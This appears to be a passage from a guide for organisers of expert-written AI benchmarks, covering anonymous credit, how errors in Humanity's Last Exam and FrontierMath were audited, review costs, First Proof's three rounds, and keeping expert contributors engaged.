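Some experts can't appear on any public list, perhaps because they work for a government laboratory or have received threats. The organiser can still write a confidential letter to an expert's head of department or promotion committee. The letter should state the expert's role, hours, number of items or reviews and how the organiser judged their quality, and give a contact who can confirm these details. It doesn't need to describe the items. The expert should approve the letter before the organiser sends it, because even the name of the project may reveal too much.

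The public paper can state, for example, that 14 virologists with doctorates wrote the questions and six others reviewed them. This gives the group some credit and helps readers judge the test's quality, but readers cannot check individual backgrounds. The author list in the *Nature* version of Humanity's Last Exam shows that some contributors were affiliated with OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, whose models the exam can test. An anonymous list hides such connections. An independent body with security clearance could inspect the names and publish a short statement on the experts' qualifications and conflicts of interest.

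Experts may also want proof that they wrote something, in case the secrecy ends. A program can turn a file into a cryptographic hash, a short code that changes completely if anyone alters the file. If the organiser publishes the hash today, the expert can keep the file secret and still prove years later that it existed when the hash was published. Wohnig and colleagues propose hashes for PeerBench, where contributors would use them to commit to their questions and answers before anyone else saw them.

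For a dangerous item, the file needs to contain the question, the expert's name and a long random string. The name ties the item to its author, and the random string stops outsiders from guessing a short question and checking the guess against the hash. The organiser should store the file, since a copy on the expert's laptop would defeat the purpose of keeping the question secret. If the item is never safe to publish, a promotion committee can ask someone with the right clearance to open the file and confirm who wrote the question.

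## Checking contributions and finding errors

An organiser who pays or credits experts for accepted items has to know which items deserve it. This is difficult on a hard test because few people know enough to check the questions. Auditors have found errors in a large share of the questions in Humanity's Last Exam and FrontierMath, even though experts had reviewed both before release.

### How Humanity's Last Exam checked its questions

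The difficulty filter came first and rejected any question that the models answered correctly. On multiple-choice questions, the models had to do worse on average than random guessing, according to *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*. If a model reached the right answer by bad reasoning, the organisers encouraged the author to change the question, for instance by altering the number of answer choices.

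One to three reviewers then spent an estimated three to five minutes each on the question. Phan and colleagues told them that they didn't have to verify the whole solution if that would take more than five minutes. *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam* (Ríos, 2025) describes this as an instruction to spend no more than five minutes, which slightly overstates it, because reviewers could take longer, though they had no particular reason to.

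The final questions were chosen in a second round. After the release, the organisers ran a "bug bounty", in which the public could report errors.

In five minutes, a reviewer can see whether a question is clear, within the rules and likely to have a single short answer, but can rarely tell whether the author's answer is right. A well-written question with a wrong answer key could therefore pass the filter and both rounds of review. The bug bounty was more likely to catch the error, because a reader who cared about one question could spend a whole evening on it. But outsiders could only report errors in questions they could see, so the private set did not get this check.

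### Why a difficulty filter concentrates errors

A difficulty filter can't distinguish a question that is too hard for the models from one whose answer key is wrong, because in both cases the models' answers don't match the key.

Suppose experts submit 1,000 items and 5% of the keys are wrong. Models fail all 50 of the wrong ones, because a correct answer doesn't match the key. They also fail 20% of the 950 sound items, which is 190. The filter admits 240 items, and 50 of them, or 21%, have wrong keys. In general, if a fraction e of submitted keys are wrong and models fail a fraction s of the sound items, the share of wrong keys among the admitted items is:

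e / (e + (1 − e)s)

The share of admitted items that are wrong rises as models improve, even if the experts are as careful as before. If models fail 10% of the sound items, 34% of the admitted items are wrong. If they fail 5%, more than half are wrong.

The assumption that models always fail an item with a wrong key is slightly too pessimistic, since a model can make the same mistake as the item's writer. Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) re-examined the whole public exam in *HLE-Verified*. On the questions whose wording or answer they changed, the models they tested had matched the original key 8% to 20% of the time. If models fail 85% of the items with wrong keys, the 21% in the example falls to 18%.

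Human review has to make up for this. In the example, reviewers would need to catch 80% of the wrong keys to bring the error rate back to the original 5%. Reviewers who don't check the solutions are unlikely to catch that many.

Authors whose questions are too easy will often reword them until the models fail, and each new version may introduce a mistake. If the mistake is in the author's own solution, models that answer correctly are marked wrong and the question passes the filter. Organisers can reduce these errors by asking authors to solve the final version from the beginning, since many will have changed the question without redoing the solution.

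### How many of the exam's answers are wrong

Published error rates for Humanity's Last Exam range from 15% to 46%, mainly because the auditors counted different things. FutureHouse, which builds AI agents for scientific research, did one audit. The exam's organisers did their own checks, and Zhai and colleagues at the Chinese technology company Alibaba published theirs in February 2026.

| Audit | Questions | What counted | Result |
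|---|---|---|---|
| Phan and colleagues | Sample of the public exam | Experts disagreed with the recorded answer | 15.4% |
| Phan and colleagues | Biology, chemistry and health | The same, in a separate peer review | About 18% |
| FutureHouse | Text-only chemistry and biology | Peer-reviewed literature directly conflicted with the answer | 29 ± 3.7% |
| Zhai and colleagues | All 2,500 public questions | The question, answer or worked solution needed a repair that they could make | 46% |

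FutureHouse checked questions with independent experts and an AI agent that searches scientific papers. Ríos reports that they covered 321 questions and found that the literature supported about half the answers, while another 20% depended on interpretation. FutureHouse then released a smaller set that had passed its checks, which it lists as 149 questions, or 46% of the 321.

An answer can conflict with the literature and still be right, although FutureHouse's headline called the answers "likely wrong". The examples in *About 30% of Humanity's Last Exam chemistry/biology answers* (2025) vary in strength. One question asked how long a single-dose ampule of medicine can be used after opening in a sterile environment. The answer key gave one hour, but FutureHouse found that the official standard seemed to allow an hour only for vials, and an independent expert agreed that the ampule should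 be used immediately. This looks like a real error, and it concerns patient safety.

Another question asked what adult snakeflies eat, and the answer key gave nectar. FutureHouse found no good source for this and cited a study in which the stomachs of related insects contained aphids and occasionally pollen. But the question's author had written that several papers recorded snakeflies feeding on nectar. Failing to find those papers is a reason to ask the author for them. It is weaker evidence of an error than a source that contradicts the answer.

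A third question was which noble gas was the rarest on Earth in 2002, and the answer given was oganesson. Scientists have made only five atoms of it, and it may be neither a gas nor noble. FutureHouse also objected that the question was trivia, which may be a good reason to leave it out but doesn't affect whether the answer is right.

The exam's organisers responded with the 18% figure. They added that it would rise to 25% if one dissenting expert were enough to flag a question, a rule they considered close to FutureHouse's method. If they are right, the different counting rules explain 7 of the 11 percentage points between the two results. The other 4 could easily come from the different samples, since the organisers' review included health questions.

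Neither rule is clearly better. If one dissenter is enough to count a question as flawed, the count includes questions on which the dissenter is wrong. Requiring more dissenters can miss an error that only one reviewer knows enough to see. An audit should report both figures, as the organisers did here.

### The 2026 re-verification

Zhai and colleagues sorted the 2,500 questions into 668 that were sound, 1,143 that they repaired and 689 whose validity they couldn't settle. Outside experts first judged the question, answer and worked solution separately. AI models then made eight attempts at each question, and Alibaba's own experts decided whether to keep it unchanged. Two outside teams independently proposed corrections to the questions that needed repair, and Alibaba's experts chose from or combined them.

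Many of the 1,143 repaired questions had the right answer but a faulty explanation, which doesn't affect a model's score. Some of the 689 unsettled questions may also be correct. Zhai and colleagues attempted repairs only in mathematics, physics, chemistry, biomedicine and computer science, where they thought experts could check the answers reliably. They left doubtful questions in other subjects unresolved.

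The paper's scores allow a rough estimate of how many errors affected scoring. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose by 38 percentage points on the questions whose wording or answer had changed, and by 10 points on the full text-only exam. If its results on the other questions stayed the same, the changed questions made up about 26% of that exam. Most other models' scores give almost the same figure. Some changes only fixed notation, so the share of questions on which a correct answer would have been marked wrong is probably lower. Together with the organisers' 15.4%, this suggests that answer-key errors affected between 15% and 25% of the public questions.

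Even the corrections can be debatable. One question was about speculative decoding, which speeds up a language model by having a draft model propose the next words and a target model accept or reject them. The task was to say how often the target would accept if both were the same model. The question's author answered slightly less than always, because computer chips perform the two calculations slightly differently. Zhai and colleagues changed the answer to exactly always, which is right in theory. An engineer could defend the original answer, so it would have been safer to specify theory or practice in the question.

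Alibaba also develops AI models, including some of those it tested on the corrected exam. Using models to look for errors is likely to find more wrong answer keys that lowered models' scores than ones that raised them, because a model that agrees with a wrong key won't flag it. The corrections may still be right, but a group with no model of its own should check a sample of them.

### FrontierMath's 2026 audit

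When Epoch AI launched FrontierMath in 2024, it said that second reviews of a random subsample had found errors in about 5% of problems. The 2026 audit found errors in 42%. The benchmark had grown, and the two reviews may have defined errors differently, but these differences are unlikely to explain an eightfold gap. The earlier reviewers probably missed most of the errors.

There had been earlier warnings that FrontierMath problems could contain errors. *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results* describes a public sample problem that made no sense as stated because a formula was wrong. Apparently nobody had reported the mistake until one reader wrote in, and the problem's author confirmed it. Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that the organization later tested GPT-5.2 models on the hardest problems and found faults in two of those problems. Because of these faults,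 several models had not received credit for correct solutions. In both cases, someone noticed the error while using the problem for another purpose.

The systematic audit began with an AI-assisted review. On 11 May 2026, Epoch AI announced in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that the review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch AI believed most of the flags were valid but waited for a thorough human review before releasing new scores.

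A month later, Epoch AI published the corrected version. It had corrected 123 and removed 5 of the original 300 problems in Tiers 1–3, the base set. In Tier 4, which contains the hardest problems, it had corrected 12 and removed 7 of the original 50. Tier 4 problems were no more likely to be faulty (38% against 43%), but Epoch AI removed a much larger share of them, perhaps because they were harder to repair.

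A third of 350 is about 117, so the final count of 147 was around 30 higher than the number the AI review had flagged by May. Either human reviewers found errors the models had missed, or further AI checks found more. An organiser who examined only the problems flagged by May would have missed at least those 30.

### Why expert review missed the errors

Epoch AI's update notice doesn't explain why its reviewers missed so many errors, but Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) offers a clue by calling them "small but critical". A model answers a FrontierMath problem by submitting a short Python program that returns the exact answer, often a whole number, and it gets one point or none. If the problem's author drops a minus sign in the last line of an otherwise correct solution, every model that solves the problem correctly scores zero.

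The blog post *FrontierMath Was Supposed to Be the Wall*, by abvx, lists lost signs, off-by-one counts, and correct solutions copied wrongly into the checking code. It gives no source for the list, so this is only a plausible guess at what "small but critical" covers.

Mistakes like these are easy to miss when reading somebody else's solution, because the reader follows the main idea, agrees with it and skims the arithmetic. A reviewer who solved the problem independently would get a different number and notice at once. But solving it can take a specialist hours or even days, so reviewers are tempted to read the author's solution instead.

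Secrecy probably made this worse. Only a small group could see most of FrontierMath, while thousands of people could look for mistakes in Humanity's Last Exam. Wrong answer keys were also hard to notice until recently, because models solved so few of the problems that another failure gave the organiser no reason to suspect the key. When several strong models independently give the same answer and it differs from the key, the key is worth rechecking.

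### The cost of a fuller review

If two people each spent five minutes on each of the 13,000 questions that reached the reviewers of Humanity's Last Exam, they would need about 2,170 hours, which would cost $195,000 at $90 an hour. If each review took an hour, they would need 26,000 hours, and the cost would rise to $2.34 million, more than four times the exam's prize pool.

Most of that money would go on questions the organisers didn't want. It is cheaper to screen all the questions quickly and then check only the chosen ones carefully. One person could spend five minutes on each of the 13,000 questions, which would take 1,083 hours. The organisers would then choose the questions they liked best, and two experts would each spend an hour on every chosen question. If a fifth of those were unusable, the organisers would have to check 3,125 to end up with 2,500, which would take 6,250 hours.

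The combined cost would be about $660,000. That is still more than the prize pool, but only 28% of the cost of checking all the submissions, and it would pay for two serious checks of every question in the public exam.

An hour per problem would be too short for FrontierMath. At eight hours per problem, one independent check of all 350 would take 2,800 hours and cost $252,000, or $720 per problem. That is within the range Epoch AI reportedly paid for writing each problem in the first version. An organiser of a test this hard should expect to spend about as much on checking a problem as on writing it. If the budget is fixed, a test with half as many items and properly checked answer keys is usually better.

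### Where to send scarce reviewers

Reviewers should answer an item before they see the author's answer. If the reviewer and author reach the same result, an arithmetic error is unlikely, though they may still share a misconception. If their results differ, they have something specific to discuss. For an item that takes days to solve, a reviewer can instead work out a simpler special case, or test the final formula on small numbers by computer.

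AI models can help the organiser decide which items to check this way first. The organiser can run several strong models a few times each and sort the items by how often the models agree on an answer that differs from the key. Items that no model gets right should also be near the top of the list, because errors are concentrated among them, as they are among items that pass a difficulty filter. An item that models from several developers solve consistently, with sound reasoning, can usually wait.

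Models' stated confidence is a weaker guide to faulty questions. Zhai and colleagues compared it before and after repairing questions with faulty wording. Average confidence rose for every model, but only by about 2 to 11 points out of 100. This suggests that faulty wording affects models' confidence, but the change is too small for an organiser to use it to identify individual faulty questions reliably.

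A human expert should make the final decision on each change to an answer key and write down the reason. If the organiser changes a key whenever the models agree with each other, the test will gradually come to measure how well a new model matches the old ones. The organiser also has to check the model provider's terms before uploading a held-out item, because leaking the test would do more harm than most errors.

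Experts should spend some of their review time on a random sample of items that no model has flagged, because otherwise the organiser learns only how many errors the models can detect. If experts check 30 of these items and find no errors, the true error rate among the unflagged items could still be as high as about 10%, by the standard rule of dividing 3 by the sample size. If they find four or five errors, the models are missing too many, and the organiser should extend the full check.

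In mathematics, software can sometimes check a long proof so that experts don't have to read it. For its Erdős benchmark, Epoch AI asks for proofs in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step. Experts then only need to check that the Lean version of the problem means the same as the original. This is much less work, but it still matters because a correct proof of a mistranslated problem would score as a success. Fifty of the 68 problems came from an existing Google collection, and Epoch AI had AI models translate the other 18. Epoch AI warns that errors may remain in those translations, since its staff aren't Lean experts.

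Some items will remain in doubt because nobody on the project knows enough about them. Zhai and colleagues label each unsettled question with the kind of expertise it needs, and an organiser can use these labels to decide whom to recruit. If 14 doubtful items all need a specialist in medieval law, recruiting one could settle them all, while three more reviews of each item by generalists would probably leave them unresolved.

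### Submissions that AI models wrote

When organisers pay or credit people for accepted items, some contributors will have a model write the items, as Soohak's organisers found. A difficulty filter offers little protection against this and can make the problem worse. If a model writes a convincing question with a wrong solution, other models' answers will differ from that solution and the question will pass as difficult.

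Software for detecting AI-written text is a poor basis for a ban. Suppose 100 of 1,000 submissions are AI-written, and a detector catches 80% of them while wrongly flagging 5% of the human ones. It flags 80 AI-written submissions and 45 human ones, so 36% of the flagged submissions are human-written. Technical questions are also short and formulaic, which makes them harder to classify. The detector may also flag an expert who used a model only to correct their English.

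Asking the author about the item is more reliable. Someone who wrote a question can usually say where the idea came from, which wrong approach is most tempting, and how the answer would change if one condition were different. A ten-minute conversation is enough. The organiser can't phone everyone in a large open call, but could speak to each contributor before their first payment and again if they suddenly submit far more than usual. Limiting how many items each person can have awaiting review also makes mass production less worthwhile.

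The rules should state what AI help is allowed. Correcting grammar and searching for related papers seem harmless. Having a model invent the question or supply the solution is a problem, because the organiser is paying for knowledge that models lack. But a ban on all AI use would also stop an expert from using a model to find a counterexample and then verifying it by hand. A workable rule is that authors must disclose how they used AI and be able to defend every step of the solution without it.

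### Turning down work without losing the contributor

Strict checking means rejecting a lot of honest work. Only about one in five of the questions that reached human reviewers ended up in the public version of Humanity's Last Exam. Many people whose questions were rejected could probably have written a better second one, if they were still willing to try.

Wikipedia's history shows how quality control can drive contributors away. Halfaker and colleagues (2013), in *The Rise and Decline of an Open Collaboration System*, studied why fewer new editors were staying on the site. The share of newcomers who edited in good faith had hardly changed since 2006, but experienced editors were undoing more of their early edits, often with semi-automatic tools volunteers had built to fight vandalism. Newcomers whose first edits were undone were less likely to continue.

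The study was observational, so part of the link may exist because less committed newcomers also made worse edits. Experts are also more used to rejection than first-time Wikipedia editors, since journals regularly turn down their papers. But journals usually give reasons, and experts can submit the paper elsewhere. An expert who gets a one-line rejection of an item for an AI evaluation doesn't learn what was wrong with it and may have no other use for it.

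A good rejection tells the author whether the item was wrong, unclear, too easy for the models or too similar to another, because each problem needs a different response. An author whose item was too easy may have done everything right and should hear that, since the standard depends on which models were available that month. For an error, the reviewer should point to the exact step, so that the author knows what to do and can see that somebody read the work. A reviewer might write, "Your argument works up to the third line, but the formula there assumes that n is even. If you can fix that by the 20th, I'll look at it again."

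It also helps to reject ideas early. An organiser can let authors try a rough idea on the models, or send a two-sentence outline to a reviewer, before they write a full solution. Losing half an hour on an idea is much less discouraging than losing a weekend. Automatic rejections are acceptable at this stage because they are immediate and the author has done little work. Once the author has written a complete item, a person should make the decision and give a name or address for questions.

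A contributor's first submission deserves more of a reviewer's time than its quality alone would justify. An extra 20 minutes costs $30 at $90 an hour, while replacing a specialist who leaves a small field of candidates means sending several more invitations and perhaps using another reviewer's time to train the replacement. Accepting a doubtful item is still no kindness to its author, whose name will be on the question if an auditor finds it faulty.

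The contribution log can show whether rejections are driving people away. For everyone whose first item failed, the organiser can record the reason, how many days they waited for a decision, and whether they submitted another. If half of those who got specific comments tried again, but only a tenth of those who got a standard message did, specific comments are probably worth the time. But reviewers may have written more to the most promising authors, so an organiser with enough submissions should choose at random who gets specific comments.

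## Getting experts to come back

An expert may like the terms, earn a fair fee, have every item accepted and still decline the next invitation. Organisers often respond by repeating the offer that worked the first time. This tends to fail because people's reasons for staying with a project often differ from their reasons for joining.

### Why people join and why they stay

In *Dynamic Changes in Motivation in Collaborative Citizen-Science Projects*, Rotman, Preece and colleagues (2012) studied volunteers and scientists on ecological projects. Volunteers mostly joined out of personal interest, such as curiosity about wildlife. When they finished a piece of work and had to decide whether to continue, acknowledgement from the scientists mattered more than it had at the start. A later study by Rotman, Hammock and colleagues (2014) found that personal interest brought in most volunteers in the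 United States, India and Costa Rica, and that those who stayed for a long time also had collaborative reasons.

Both studies rely on people's own accounts of their motives, and birdwatchers' motives may differ from virologists'. But the pattern seems likely to hold for evaluations, because the usual attractions wear off. Someone who has already earned authorship through Humanity's Last Exam and seen what the best models can do needs another reason to write more questions.

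*First Proof, Second Proof* describes a similar mixture of motives. Its author, Gilbert, wrote a problem for First Proof, the mathematicians' test of AI-generated proofs. Gilbert had fun playing with models without paying for them, and found the work a relief from feeling "burned-out, cynical, demoralized". But the mathematicians at the problem-writing workshop also discussed at length whether they should be paid for such valuable data, and what their work meant for graduate students. A bigger model budget wouldn't settle either question. An organiser should therefore ask people at the end of each round what would make another one worthwhile, instead of relying on the reasons they gave when they signed up.

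### First Proof's three rounds

First Proof ran three rounds in 2026 and changed its demands on experts each time.

| Round | Longest human proof | AI systems | Who checked the answers | Problems solved by at least one system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February | 5 pages | Open to anyone | Volunteers on a message board | At least 6 of 10 |
| June | 8 pages | 4 | About 30 referees, meeting at Harvard | 7 of 10 |
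| October | 12 pages | 5 | 30 referees, meeting at Carnegie Mellon | 10 of 10 |

Eleven mathematicians ran the February round without funding. They took ten problems from their own research, put them online and gave everyone a week to answer (Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues, *First Proof*, 2026). They didn't grade the answers formally. Moskowitz, in *First Proof’s second batch of math problems test AI*, reports that some of the answers were nearly impossible to check.

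It was also hard to tell how much help the systems had received. OpenAI admitted that its staff sometimes suggested retrying strategies that had looked fruitful, although the project's rules banned such help (quoted in the introduction to Kolda's *The Future of Math Research in the Age of AI*, a guest post by one of the 11).

For the June round, the organisers set up a nonprofit, the First Proof Foundation, and ran the tests themselves. Problem writers met in April at the Simons Institute for the Theory of Computing and, according to Gilbert, prepared about 20 problems. The referees met on two fixed days, 4 and 5 June, instead of holding an open-ended discussion. They graded answers labelled with animal names, such as Ocelot and Badger, so they didn't know which AI system had written each one.

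Abouzaid and colleagues also gave referees a test for the hardest decision, whether an error needed minor or major revision. An error needed only minor revision if a mathematician in the field could fix it so reliably that nobody would have to review the correction. A rule like this saves referees from arguing about what "minor" means.

Refereeing was still a lot of work. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (Jiang et al., 2026) reproduces the referees' 100 recommendations on all 39 answers, including 45 rejections. That is just over three recommendations per referee. Thirty referees working two eight-hour days comes to 480 hours, or nearly five hours per recommendation. Abouzaid told Moskowitz that a main finding of the round was "how hard it is to check these solutions".

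For October, the organisers therefore introduced negative scores, so that a system scored higher for giving no answer than for giving a wrong one. *From Solvers to Research* (2026), a survey of AI in mathematics, points out that the evaluation thereby accounts for the burden of reading incorrect proofs. Siege, an Anthropic system, declined five of the ten problems. Each answer would have needed two or three referees, so this saved 10 to 15 reports. The rule had less effect on Humanize, a system built on Kimi K3, a model whose weights anyone can download. Every answer Humanize submitted contained major errors.

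ProofCouncil, from an academic team, was the best system in October, with nine correct answers. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had seven, MerLean four, Siege three and Humanize none. The improvement since June is real, but the problems and scoring both changed, so *From Solvers to Research* advises against combining the two rounds into one success rate.

### Taking money from the companies under test

First Proof began as a free experiment, and funding it was awkward because the obvious donors were the companies whose systems it might test. The foundation asked them for unrestricted donations and received some from Anthropic and OpenAI. It spends this money on creating problems and assessing answers, including the research funding for referees, but not on paying its directors or its editorial board, which decides the final verdicts. For the third round, First Proof (2026) says it used the two companies'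 donations only for scientific and outreach activities, and also names Google.org, the American defence research agency DARPA and two other funds as supporters.

"Unrestricted" means the donor can't attach conditions, such as a veto over publication, but the foundation still has an interest in receiving another donation next year. The blind grading is better protection, because a referee who wanted to please OpenAI would have to guess which answers were OpenAI's. First Proof also published a score of three out of ten for Siege while taking Anthropic's money, which is some evidence that donors aren't treated leniently.

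The problem writers accepted a stricter rule than the foundation did, promising to do no work for AI companies from March to September. A mathematician who would otherwise have consulted for five hours a week at $90 an hour gave up about $13,500 over those 30 weeks. An organiser who asks for such a promise should keep it short and expect some experts to refuse a second one, even if they enjoyed the first round.

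### Who returned to First Proof

The February paper had 11 authors. Four of them, Mohammed Abouzaid, Nikhil Srivastava, Rachel Ward and Lauren Williams, organised the second round in June and wrote the October report. None of the 11 was among the 17 people who contributed problems to the second round.

That return rate is sensible for problem writers, though it would be alarming for referees. Each problem needs a short, complete, unpublished proof, and few mathematicians have another one ready four months later. The organisers also wanted a spread of fields and locations, which favours new people. Some of the seven who didn't return as writers may have helped as referees.

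First Proof keeps its referees' names secret, so outsiders can't count how many of the 30 referees in October had also served in June. The organisers could publish that number without naming anyone, and it would be one of the most useful figures for anyone planning a similar project.

The next round is due in the first half of January 2027, about three months after the last. Anyone who referees in June, October and January will have given up six working days plus travel within eight months.

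### What experiments show about keeping people active

*Intervention Strategies for Increasing Engagement in Crowdsourcing* (Segal et al., 2016) reports a controlled test on Galaxy Zoo, Zooniverse's galaxy-classification project. A program predicted when a volunteer was about to stop, and some volunteers saw a message about how helpful their contributions were. The message significantly increased how much they contributed when it arrived at the predicted moment, but not when it arrived at a random time.

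Getting a chemist to come back after six months is harder than getting someone to classify a few more galaxies, but galaxy-classification projects can still suggest when to contact reviewers. A personal message sent when a reliable reviewer starts to slow down probably does more good than a December newsletter sent to everyone.

The content of a message can also backfire. Chen, Harper and colleagues (2010), in *Social Comparisons and Contributions to Online Communities*, told users of the film-rating site MovieLens how many films the median user had rated. Users below the median increased their monthly ratings by 530%, while those above it cut theirs by 62%. The increase is so large partly because people who rarely rate films start from a low base. The drop is more worrying for an evaluation, because a reviewer who learns that they have checked four times as many items as their colleagues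 may reasonably decide to do less, and in a narrow field there may be nobody else who can take over. If organisers use comparisons at all, it is safer to send them privately to people who have done little.

### Measures an organiser can take

**Showing people what their work revealed** has the best experimental support. Grant, Campbell and colleagues (2007) studied paid callers who raised money for university scholarships in *Impact and the Art of Motivation Maintenance*. One group briefly met a student who had benefited. A month later, its members spent 142% more time on the phone and raised 171% more money. Callers who only read and discussed a letter from the student showed no significant improvement. The experiment was small and the job was repetitive, so organisers shouldn't expect gains this large from professors. But it suggests that a conversation with someone who used the results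 would motivate experts more than another thank-you email.

First Proof publishes the problems, answers and referee reports within a week of the grading meeting, and it presented the June results in a public webinar. A secret evaluation can't do that, but its organiser can phone a problem's author and say, "Five of the nine models we tested solved it, and two found a shorter solution than yours." If a government body used the results to decide on a safeguard, one of its staff could join the call.

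The evidence for limiting requests is weaker, but it does come from expert reviewers. Fox, Albert and Vines (2017) found that people invited to review for six journals in ecology and evolution were less likely to agree the more invitations they received in a year. Editors didn't assign the invitations at random, however, and may write most often to the busiest scientists. The share of invitations that produced a review also fell from 56% to 37% between 2003 and 2015, but Fox and colleagues doubt that fatigue was the main reason, because the average reviewer wasn't receiving many more invitations than before. A limit is still easy to try. An organiser could agree with each referee on a maximum of, say, two rounds a year and keep to it even when a deadline is close.

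Meeting in person has some experimental support too. Boudreau and colleagues (2017) randomly assigned researchers at Harvard Medical School to 90-minute sessions where they shared information about their work. Attending the same session made two researchers 75% more likely to apply for a grant together. This is good evidence that short meetings create working relationships among specialists, though not that they bring referees back.

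Meetings also get the work done. First Proof's referees finished within two days a job that could have taken months by post. *Benchmarks in Leipzig* describes a workshop-based project whose contributors wrote 100 research-level questions, and 39 of the contributors tried out ideas in 483 chats with AI models. Neither project compared its meeting with remote work. Travel also excludes people with small children, heavy teaching loads or visa problems, so organisers who rely on meetings should pay for childcare and let some people take part remotely.

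There is little direct evidence on rotating roles. Rotation seems most useful for people whose job is to find fault with others' work. A reviewer could write items in the next round, or advise on which answers need a third referee, as First Proof's problem writers did. Rotation is less suitable when it moves experts outside their subject, because a virologist tired of the work still judges virology better than a chemist new to it.

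**Promoting good contributors to reviewers** gives them something new to do and more say in the project. Bryant, Forte and Bruckman (2005), in *Becoming Wikipedian*, interviewed nine active Wikipedia editors, who had typically started by fixing articles on subjects they knew and had come to care about the encyclopaedia as a whole. Interviews with people who stayed can't show that responsibility made them stay, since the keenest people also tend to take on more. A project with more suitable candidates than reviewing places could easily test whether promotion helps by choosing among them at random.

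Promotion also brings a security risk. In 2024 a developer found a back door in XZ Utils, a compression tool used in many Linux systems. Someone using the name Jia Tan had added it after about two years of helpful contributions, which persuaded the overstretched maintainer to share control of the project. An evaluation's reviewers may see its held-out items, so the organiser should check who contributors are before promoting them, however useful they have been.

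### Checking other people's answers

AI systems can produce long proofs far more cheaply than people can check them. GPT-6 Astra's attempts at all ten October problems cost $36. At the June pace of nearly five hours per report, having two or three referees check each answer would take 96 to 144 hours in total. At $90 an hour, that would cost $8,640 to $12,960, at least 240 times the cost of producing the answers.

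Some mathematicians have started to object to checking AI companies' results for free. The *Open Letter about the Mathathon* (2026) opposes a Caltech event at which participants use AI models on open research problems, with $2 million in credits from Anthropic and OpenAI. The letter says that researchers have to verify, explain and sometimes discredit results that companies announce, and that this labour "goes uncompensated, uncredited, and unacknowledged". It doesn't establish how many mathematicians feel this way, but a referee who has just spent a weekend checking a company's announcement has less patience for an evaluation, even one run by somebody else.

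The best remedy is to send experts fewer bad answers. Negative scoring is one way to do this. The Ramanujan Machine (2026) explicitly aimed to avoid "an unstructured and overwhelming verification process" in its July challenge. Answers had to be explicit formulas for mathematical constants, and a computer can test such a formula to many decimal places before anybody reads the proof. An organiser can also cap the length of answers, as First Proof does. They can also stop refereeing a system's answers after the first several turn out to be hopeless, provided the rules said so in advance.

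People also leave for reasons other than fatigue. In *Why Do People Give Up FLOSSing?*, Miller, Widder and colleagues (2019) surveyed established open-source developers who had stopped contributing. Respondents most often mentioned a transition such as changing jobs or leaving academia. A lighter workload would not have kept some of them. An organiser who treats every departure as burnout may miss the simpler remedy of asking when the new job will have settled down and writing again then.

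### Distressing material in red-teaming

Red-teamers have a different problem from referees, because they have to imagine what a malicious person would want and keep asking for it. Pendse and colleagues argue in *When Testing AI Tests Us* (2025) that this can harm mental health in ways specific to the job. Unlike content moderators, who see terrible things that other people made, red-teamers help make them, perhaps by spending an afternoon pretending to be a child abuser. Pendse and colleagues base their advice on professions with similar demands, including actors, therapists and conflict photographers. The comparison is reasonable, but it doesn't show how often red-teamers come to harm.

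Other evidence is more reassuring. In *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, Ganguli and colleagues (2022) recruited 324 American crowdworkers to attack Anthropic's models and found that participants enjoyed the work and felt motivated by making AI less harmful. However, the people who did most of the work were probably the ones who minded it least, because those who disliked it could easily stop, which is harder for a contractor who needs the income.

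Organisers can take several precautions without waiting for better studies:

- Describe the worst material in plain words before people sign up, and let them exclude topics without giving a reason or losing pay.
- Limit the hours anyone spends on the most disturbing topics, and move people to something milder afterwards.
- End each session with a short conversation, so that the last thing a person does isn't playing the attacker.
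- Make sure the confidentiality agreement allows red-teamers to talk to a therapist about the work.

A payment scheme can undermine all of this if it gives the largest bonuses for attacks on the worst topics, because the people who most need money will stay on those topics the longest.

### Seeing a hard problem solved within months

Experts who write very hard items also see models solve them. Joshua Greene and Duncan McCoy spent four or five months in total on the work behind their June problem for First Proof. Two AI systems solved it within the 24-hour limit, and all three referees rated both proofs essentially flawless. None of the four systems made substantial progress on Larry Guth's metric geometry problem in June, but by mid-September the system built by Jiang and colleagues had solved it.

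People react to this in different ways. Gilbert describes a junior mathematician at the workshop who had a model read recent papers in his field and suggest new questions. One suggestion was good enough for a research paper, and he was "stunned, excited, and demoralized all at the same time". After OpenAI released solutions to many open problems in October, Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026) collected mathematicians' first thoughts. Roman Sauer found a favourite technique from his own papers in the solutions to two very different problems. He called the solutions "deeply creative" and wrote, "I am stunned." These are immediate reactions from people who chose to write in, so they are poor evidence of who will still want to write problems next year.

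An organiser can at least avoid making the disappointment worse by saying in the invitation that models may solve the item within months, and that a solved item is still useful because it shows when AI's abilities changed. Promising that the test will stay hard for years is likely to embarrass everyone involved. Gilbert's own problem went into First Proof's public set instead of the formal benchmark, after OpenAI's rapid progress in combinatorics suggested that models would soon overcome the one step that had been giving them trouble.

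When a model solves an item, the organiser should tell the item's author before they read about it online. The author is one of the few people who can judge whether the model found a new idea or adapted a published one, as three systems did with Richard Schwartz's June problem about Möbius bands. Asking and paying for that judgement gives the author a reason to come back that doesn't depend on inventing an even harder item.

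## Handling disputes and departures

A referee whose payment is two months late, or an author who finds that a reviewer has changed their answer, can complain or leave. Leaving is usually easier, since most outside experts have another job and owe the project no notice. Organisers therefore have to settle disputes while the people involved still think complaining is worthwhile.

### Five kinds of dispute

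The organiser should first work out what a dispute is about, because the person who can settle a late payment is rarely the right one to judge a proof.

| What people contest | First sign | Who should decide | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | An expert asks twice about the same invoice | Someone with authority to pay who did not reject the work | Pay the undisputed part at once and settle the rest by a fixed date |
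| Authorship | A contributor asks how the organiser drew up the author list | Someone who is not on the list, using the rule written at the start | Correct the list, and the published paper if necessary |
| Whether an answer is right | Author and reviewer still disagree after one exchange | Two specialists who solve the item without seeing either answer | Correct, reword or retire the item, then rescore |
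| Use of the work | Experts ask who the client is, or hold back their best ideas | A contact outside the leadership, going by the written terms | Stop further sharing, tell everyone affected and let authors withdraw unshared items |
| Control of the project | Private complaints turn into a joint letter | A mediator or panel that both sides accept | Pause the decision and consult people before making it again |

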